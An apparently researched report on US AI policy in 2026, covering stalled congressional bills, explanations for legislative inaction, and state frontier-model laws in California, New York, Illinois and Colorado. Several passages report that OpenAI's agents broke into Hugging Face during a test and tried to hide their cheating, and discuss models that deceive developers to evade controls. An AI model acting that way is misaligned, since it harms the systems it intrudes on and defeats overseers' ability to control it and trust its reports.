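On 28 September, as the Senate began its final week before the election, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described passing the bill on data centers' electricity costs as the only action Congress could plausibly take before the vote. By the next day, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

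That Tuesday, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Belmore reported, citing Warner's office, that Cruz objected. Exactly a year earlier, Hawley had introduced S. 2938, which was still waiting in Cruz's committee. Cruz had also blocked the AI bills of 2024. Less than three weeks before Warner's request, he had spoken about catastrophic risks on television, so he evidently accepted that some law might be needed, even though he opposed Warner's.

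On Wednesday 30 September, while Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on rogue AI agents, Senate Democrats blocked the data center bill, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). Within two days, Republicans had blocked a safety bill and Democrats an energy bill. Warner said on Thursday that he would keep pushing, but he expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November.

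### The task force, the election and the defense bill

On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Trump had called the danger a hoax. Like the June order, the task force gave the government no new powers over developers.

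In early November President Trump did not object to guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to the Reuters story *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The midterm elections did more to change the prospects for a law. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January and take over the committee chairs, including Cruz's at the Commerce Committee, so he will no longer be able to keep a bill such as S. 2938 waiting there. He can still object to unanimous consent, and Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster. Hawley would be an obvious Republican vote for his own bill.

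The exit polls gave the new majority only weak evidence of public demand for AI safety testing. Large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but a voter can oppose a data center because of electricity bills, noise or water use and have no opinion about rogue agents. Politicians are likely to win votes by limiting data centers, which could slow AI development somewhat.

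When Congress returned, the annual defense bill was its best remaining chance to pass AI legislation. On 3 December lawmakers were considering stricter controls on exports of AI chips as part of the bill, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). These controls would limit the computing power available to foreign developers, mainly Chinese ones, but would not require American companies to test models, report incidents or keep an off switch.

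### What changed, and what did not

Coxon's warning drew attention to bills that already existed. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was a year old, Lieu and Moran's had been public for almost seven weeks, and Sanders and Casar had announced theirs five days earlier. The sponsors deserve credit for doing this work before the panic began. Since the bills already existed, a shortage of proposals cannot explain why nothing passed.

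Party positions became less predictable. Touchberry (2026) reports in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but members disagreed widely within each party. Hawley wanted compulsory testing, Luna wanted a special session and Moran wanted a kill switch, while their party's Speaker and president wanted little or no action. Among Democrats, Sanders's allies were proposing a permanent ban, while an anonymous colleague thought Coxon was wrong. These divisions make cross-party bills possible but make it harder for either party's leaders to settle on one.

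Solender noted that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises, citing the large infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The alarm in September led to letters, briefings and a caucus, but it was unlike those crises. The pandemic had already killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, while the break-in at Hugging Face had hurt nobody and the worst of what Coxon feared was years away.

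Federal law on frontier models did not change between July and early December. If another company's agents had escaped from a test then, the government would still have had to rely on voluntary cooperation or laws written for other purposes.

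## Why do warnings heard in hearings so seldom become law?

By autumn 2026, members of Congress had heard warnings about frontier AI many times and had introduced bills that addressed most of them. Political scientists, campaigners and the members themselves give several explanations for why no law has passed, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

### What members gain from a hearing

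Each member usually gets five minutes to speak at a hearing. Some use the time to learn from the witness, and others make a speech for voters, donors or the press. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park calls such speeches "grandstanding", and measured it across 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016 in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021).

Park paid online workers to read pairs of paragraphs from the transcripts and choose the one that sounded more like grandstanding. The definition of grandstanding included praising or denouncing someone, taking a position on a policy, and asking questions meant to embarrass a witness. Park then trained software on the workers' 30,000 comparisons and used it to score about a million statements for grandstanding, from 0 to 100.

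The same member's grandstanding score was about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the House and the president belonged to different parties. The gap was about 1.3 points when the majority party also held the White House. Both gaps are modest, since a member's score typically varied by about 4.3 points between Congresses. Members also grandstanded more on committees where the chair writes most of the bills, such as Appropriations, and on those where the president has most of the power, such as Foreign Affairs. Park concludes that members make speeches when they have little chance to make policy. If so, grandstanding is more a result of stalled lawmaking than a cause of it.

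Voters may still encourage grandstanding. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, found that members whose grandstanding score rose by ten points tended to gain about 0.7 percentage points of the vote at the next election. Members who became more effective at passing bills gained no extra votes, though they did receive more money from political action committees, which collect campaign donations. Park does not claim that these correlations prove a cause. But a member who wants to be re-elected has little reason to prefer a little-watched committee session on amending a bill to a televised hearing.

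Grandstanding doesn't explain very well why warnings about AI seldom become law. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) found that members grandstand more in hearings about a problem than in hearings about a proposed solution, and most of the frontier AI hearings were about a problem. But they also found that hearings on science and technology had the lowest average grandstanding scores of any subject. At the first Senate hearings in 2023, members spent much of their time on practical questions about licenses, tests and agencies.

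### Who gets invited

The choice of witnesses may matter more than the speeches. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You classified 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. About a quarter were federal officials. Officials and researchers gave the most analytical testimony, measured by the share of words associated with evidence and reasoning.

Committees invite more officials, researchers and companies to testify when they have no specific bill to consider. Once they have one, they turn to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell them how the people affected will react.

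*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) lists 21 witnesses at Richard Blumenthal's six AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. None was a federal official, so the hearings had nobody from the agencies that would have had to enforce a law. The only serving government official was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who appeared at the hearing on election deepfakes. Leach writes that the technology industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but this doesn't match the list of 21 and seems to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who had criticized the companies. By a stricter count, eight of the 21 worked for technology companies, which is still a large share.

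Leach argues that companies shaped the debate by supplying its assumptions, and that senators repeated the companies' claims without the caveats. In May 2023, Sam Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but current systems couldn't. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also told the July hearing that a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen, although two of its witnesses, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for one.

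Leach chose the statements to illustrate themes, so they can't show how much the companies' assumptions affected any senator's vote. Blumenthal later proposed licensing, which most of the industry did not want.

### Many committees and a short calendar

By the autumn of 2025, almost every congressional committee was holding AI hearings and introducing AI bills, according to BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025). *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists four in one week that September. At one of them, the House subcommittee chair Darrell Issa said it was "perhaps the last" hearing before a markup.

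With so many committees involved, no chair has to answer for the lack of a law, and several can claim a say in any broad bill. Ruben Gallego's proposed AI committee might help, but some members privately objected that it could clash with existing committees over jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had not decided in September whether to create one, Solender reported. A new committee might also lack the power to write bills. The House select committee on China, for example, has taken a close interest in AI but mainly investigates and makes recommendations, according to the law firm Freshfields.

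The election calendar also gives members a reason to wait, even when they don't oppose regulation. In June 2026, when Altman toured the Capitol to promote OpenAI's plan for federal oversight, Semafor asked Senator Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass something that year. "It's June," she replied. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the legislation. Some Republicans, including Josh Hawley, didn't want to give the AI companies anything that looked like a win.

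But veto points can't be the whole explanation, because successful bills have to get past them too. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2. Bills with that much support can still fail, as the testing center and data center bills did, but they have a much better chance than bills that split the parties.

### The missing technical staff

Congress used to have its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study new technologies for its committees. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House, which had promised to shrink the government, eliminated the office's funding.

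Ban and colleagues studied what happened next at the two House committees that had relied on the office most, Energy and Commerce and the Science Committee. These committees might have been expected to call more outside experts to fill the gap. Instead, the share of their witnesses who came from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24%, compared with committees that had made little use of the office, and it had not recovered by 2000. The OTA's staff had known the scientists and could help a committee to sort through competing opinions, so without them committees may have struggled even to choose whom to invite. (The House cut committee staff in the same year, which may account for some of the fall.)

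No single body replaced the Office of Technology Assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 and has published assessments of generative AI. The Congressional Research Service explains bills and policy. The House's AI task force produced a long report but disbanded at the end of 2024. Members have also relied heavily on briefings from AI companies.

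Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks technology executives encourage the belief that AI is too hard for Congress to understand. In comments the institute posted, she called this "a convenient narrative" that shifts responsibility from elected officials to the industry.

A shortage of expertise probably makes AI bills vaguer and slower to write, and it helps explain why nobody could say how much money the testing center needed. But it doesn't explain why the center's bill then waited for a floor vote, since its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has a master's degree in AI and had already persuaded the whole Science Committee.

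### When experts disagree

The senior House Democrat who dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning treated an extreme prediction as a reason to doubt the person making it. That rule works poorly for catastrophes, because even an accurate warning about one will sound extreme. But the lawmaker can't check the science personally and hears from many people who are sure of things that never happen. Marcus and Bengio had already disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive, so a member who wanted to wait could easily find an expert who supported waiting.

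Congress's procedures make experts look evenly divided. A committee's chair has the final say over most witnesses, but the minority party has the right to call its own. In May 2025, a House subcommittee heard from the US Chamber of Commerce and the R Street Institute, which both warned that European-style regulation would hold back American AI. The Democrats' witness argued that state laws were the only protection against large technology companies while Congress failed to act, according to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*. Members learn from such a panel what each party's allies think, but very little about how many experts hold each view.

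Even so, several stalled bills did not depend on extinction forecasts. People who disagree completely about superintelligence can support a duty to report break-ins by AI agents or more funding to measure what models can do. Something else must explain why those modest bills failed.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Fortune (2026) calculated that Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

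The specialist AI developers spend less but are catching up. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both records, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its lobbying covered subjects including export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), so not all of this money was spent trying to prevent regulation.

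AI money also went into the 2026 elections, mostly through two rival networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on Molly White's election-spending tracker. The network and its affiliated nonprofits say they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS (2026) reported. The tracker, based on the super PACs' public filings, shows $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent.

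Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its parent nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to one of its super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Some OpenAI staff may therefore have been funding the campaign against the side their company's president supports.

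The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's law on frontier models and was running for Congress. According to Fortune (2026), pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, though other tallies are lower. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and said he would not take his cues from either company.

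After that, AI groups avoided most close races. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, in the last week of October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on one of those races was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in all, and that most Republicans backed by either side lost.

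Money can still influence members who never face an attack ad. Leading the Future copied the approach of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office links the crypto industry's campaign spending to a later law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of assets such as the dollar. But in 2026 Brown won back a Senate seat despite $64 million in crypto spending. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) thinks these groups got much of their power from members' fear of them, and have now lost a good deal of that power.

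The timing also counts against campaign money as the main explanation. Leading the Future started in August 2025, after the bills of 2023 and 2024 had already failed. Companies supported the 2024 package, and Ted Cruz and a few other Republican senators stopped it, so industry lobbying doesn't explain that failure. Supporters of light regulation haven't got the national law they want either. Both sides have rich donors, and a bill can be blocked at many points, so each side finds it easier to stop the other's bills than to pass its own.

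### Waiting for a disaster

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described lawmaking as three separate streams. In the first, people notice problems. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years and whether or not anyone wants them. The third is politics, meaning elections, public mood and who holds office. A law becomes likely when the three come together in what Kingdon called a "policy window". Windows close quickly, so advocates need to have a proposal ready.

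Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined one way policy windows open, through what Birkland called focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time.

The Hugging Face breach fits most of this definition. It was sudden, and it suggested that worse could follow. It also moved AI up the agenda, as Birkland's theory predicts. But reaching the agenda doesn't guarantee a law, and two American drug laws help show what else may be needed.

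#### 1938: Elixir Sulfanilamide

In September 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not its safety, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had mislabeled the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

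A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933, and the Senate had passed versions of it in 1935 and 1937. But makers of patent medicines and some of the newspapers that ran their advertisements opposed it, and lawmakers could not agree on whether the FDA or the FTC should police drug advertising. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The disaster also led Congress to add a rule that companies must submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, although they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

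#### 1962: thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on drug prices in December 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961. By June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed much of it. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve a sedative called thalidomide because she wasn't satisfied with the evidence of its safety. The drug had caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe, many of whom died. The United States had only a few cases, from samples the company had given to doctors.

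Congress passed the drug bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and get FDA approval before selling it. The law left out Kefauver's proposals to lower prices by weakening patents, which had been central to his bill.

Most of this had little to do with thalidomide. The drug worked well as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market, and the 1938 law had already given Kelsey enough power to block it. Kingdon's theory explains this rather well, because a policy window opened and Congress passed the proposal that happened to be ready.

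#### What the drug laws suggest about AI

Both stories are somewhat encouraging for the sponsors of today's AI bills. The 1938 law passed after five years of failure, and Kefauver's bill went from near defeat to unanimous passage in about four months. Thalidomide also shows that Congress can act even when most of the victims are not American. If an AI system killed people in another country, Congress might well act, and it would probably start with the bills it already had, so their sponsors should fix the weaknesses in them now.

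But it is easy to pick disasters that led to laws and overlook those that didn't. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a Senate proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers failed with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The president's party had about three-quarters of the Senate in 1938 and nearly two-thirds in 1962. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January 2027, and the president belongs to the other party.

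The drug cases also had simpler facts. Each involved one product whose effects investigators could trace, and a modest animal test would have shown that Massengill's mixture was poisonous. No comparable test can show that a frontier model is safe. The FDA already had inspectors, doctors and some legal powers, while the government's AI testing center relies on companies' cooperation.

The most serious difference is that the FDA could recover nearly all of the elixir that patients had not yet drunk, and the deaths stopped. Nobody can recall a model that has copied itself to computers around the world, or one whose weights anyone can download. If the first AI disaster is as bad as some of the witnesses fear, a law passed eight months later won't help much.

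### Perhaps members simply disagree

The lack of a law may be an ordinary result of disagreement, though much of this discussion assumes that Congress should have passed one and that something got in its way. Senators who heard the same witnesses disagreed about whether to create an agency, and later about whether limits on AI would help China. Some members think current law is enough or that the predictions are wrong. A legislature that passes nothing when its members disagree this much may be representing the public fairly well.

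The TAKE IT DOWN Act supports this view, because Congress passed a law on AI when nearly everyone agreed. Disagreement on the merits is also the simplest explanation for the failure of the boldest proposals, such as Altman's licensing agency and the ban on superintelligence proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Neither has probably had a majority in either chamber since 2023.

Ordinary disagreement is a much worse explanation for the failure to establish the testing center in law. Bills to do so had support from both parties in 2024 and again in 2026, but they stalled. Members agreed on a modest bill and still couldn't get a vote on it, so the blame here falls on the procedure and the few people who control it.

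## What have the states enacted?

While bills on frontier models stalled in Congress, California, New York and Illinois passed laws. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. None of the laws lets the state block the release of a dangerous model. California's first bill was much stricter but did not become law.

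### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check who was buying large amounts of it for AI training, and why, according to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*. The state attorney general could have sued over harm, and an early version of the bill created a Frontier Model Division to oversee these rules.

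The industry fought SB 1047 hard. The shutdown requirement was one of its most controversial parts and went well beyond anything European negotiators had considered for the EU's AI Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous.

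Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, they would design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them, while the government would get ways to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma behind this approach. A legislature that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed, so the first law should produce evidence for later ones.

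### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and rewrote it that summer based on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

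Large developers have four main duties:

1. They publish a safety framework, which explains how they set danger thresholds, test models against them, protect model weights and manage the risks of using models inside the company.
2. When they release a new model, they publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
3. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
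4. They report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones.

SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely up to the company. The bill sets no particular standard for it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But a company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about it, can face a fine. It can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This publication requirement could matter a good deal because it makes it harder to weaken commitments quietly,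 which the Future of Life Institute has warned many frontier developers are doing, KQED reported.

The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no other law. William Saunders had asked the US Senate for this kind of protection a year earlier.

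SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no new liability for harm and no duties for companies that rent out computing power. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added annual outside audits to the bill, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Later amendments removed the audits. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

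Those cuts help explain why the second bill succeeded. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly turned an existing practice into a legal duty, and the revenue threshold spared start-ups from most of it. Newsom could also say that he was following his own experts. His stated reason for the veto explains much less, because SB 53 also selects models by size. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

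Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group mainly objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators that they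 would rewrite it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the new version, which replaced most of the act with California's wording.

The final version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and charge large developers for its costs. Those developers must file a statement of ownership before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than the licensing Sam Altman once proposed, because the office cannot turn a developer down for safety reasons. It can, however, write rules and consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, which may be the most useful difference from California's law.

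Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Illinois House passed it unanimously and five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

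The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the outside audit that California and New York had dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days. The audit checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law, including following its own framework, but does not establish whether the model is safe.

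| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers using over 10^26 operations to train a model; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
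| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plan and audit in 2028 |

California's SB 53 and Illinois's law both require an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the employee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) incorrectly describes the Illinois channel as an advance on California's rules.

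The fines are small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The companies probably care more about publicity and the risk of a lawsuit.

Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts had not become law by June 2026, the end of the period CSIS covered. The Michigan bill, sponsored by Republican Sarah Lightner, includes compulsory audits, while the Massachusetts bill is milder.

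### The first test

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights or a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The agents tried to hide their cheating, so the deception clause arguably applied, but the state would still have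 had to connect the deception to a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 probably wouldn't trigger a report there either. Their 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that developers have to report. This is the most serious flaw in the three laws, because break-ins like this are the early evidence that "trust but verify" was supposed to collect.

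Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, had written three binding laws between them. On 4 September, they called on the AI companies to agree on a voluntary industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Two weeks later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047 (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Newsom leaves office in January, and the next governor can cancel the order.

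No fine under SB 53 was publicly known as of early December 2026. Nobody outside the government can say how many incident reports companies have filed, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized annual summaries beginning on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### Colorado's broader law

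Colorado acted before any of them, passing the first comprehensive state AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. The law dealt with a different problem, discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place in school. Developers and the businesses using such systems would have had to use reasonable care to prevent it. The businesses would also have needed risk management programs and yearly assessments of their systems' effects.

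Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act "with reservations" and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). Legislators couldn't agree on revisions during the 2025 session, and in a special session called by Polis they only postponed the law until 30 June 2026. In April 2026 a federal court put enforcement on hold while Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the law's constitutionality (Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026)).

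On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 law's main duties never applied. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (2026), it drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments, and relies mainly on disclosure.

Colorado's experience is only partly comparable with California's. The frontier laws apply to a few very large AI companies, most of which already did much of what the laws require. Colorado's law applied to employers, landlords, hospitals and schools, few of which had a risk management program for AI, so it had many more opponents. Even so, Colorado, California and New York each adopted a disclosure law after a governor objected to stricter requirements.

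### Why states can move faster

The simplest explanation is party control. Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois, so the governor and legislative leaders can settle their differences within one party. In New York, Hochul signed a bill she partly disliked, counting on the legislature to pass the agreed changes three months later. A president could hardly count on Congress to do the same.

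State legislatures also work under firm deadlines. SB 53 passed the California Assembly on 12 September 2025 and had its final Senate vote the next day, at the end of that year's session. The bill went from introduction to signature in less than nine months. Once one state has a workable text, others can copy it, as New York and Illinois did.

Most state senates need only a simple majority to pass a bill. The final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8 in a 40-seat chamber (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)), which is more than the three-fifths the US Senate requires to end a filibuster, and the Illinois bill would also have met that threshold easily. A filibuster rule might have made the sponsors compromise earlier, but it wouldn't have stopped either bill in its final form.

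### The limits of lawmaking by states

Most states couldn't easily repeat this. California, New York and Illinois are among the few states whose legislatures work close to full time, while Colorado's regular session lasts 120 days a year and Texas's lasts 140 days every two years. A short session forces legislators to make decisions, but they may have to wait many months to fix a mistake or, as in Colorado, rely on the governor to call them back.

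Many state legislators have few staff of their own, and expertise in frontier AI is scarce even in California, which relied on an outside expert group to design its approach. According to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has since joined the California emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. States compete with the companies they regulate for the same small group of experts.

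Counts of state AI bills are a misleading guide to what states have enacted on frontier AI. Adam Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Very few of them concern frontier models, and only three frontier-model laws existed by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

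Thierer, of the R Street Institute, also objected that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". He has a point, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, and people in the other 47 had no vote on it. The complaint about a confusing patchwork of rules is weaker for frontier models, because the three laws share most of their text. AEI, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

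The three states also allow federal rules to replace theirs in limited cases. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its law, SB 315, only if the substitute requires outside audits that are at least as strict, and no federal law does.

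## May Washington override the states?

Illinois can't hold Congress to that condition. Under Article VI of the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call "preemption". One act of Congress could override all three frontier-model laws. Republican leaders have been trying since May 2025 to pass a law overriding state AI rules, so far without success, and President Trump can't override those rules on his own.

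### How preemption works

Preemption is express when Congress lists in a statute the kinds of state law it displaces. Judges still have to decide how far the wording reaches, and a small change in a phrase can determine whether dozens of state laws survive.

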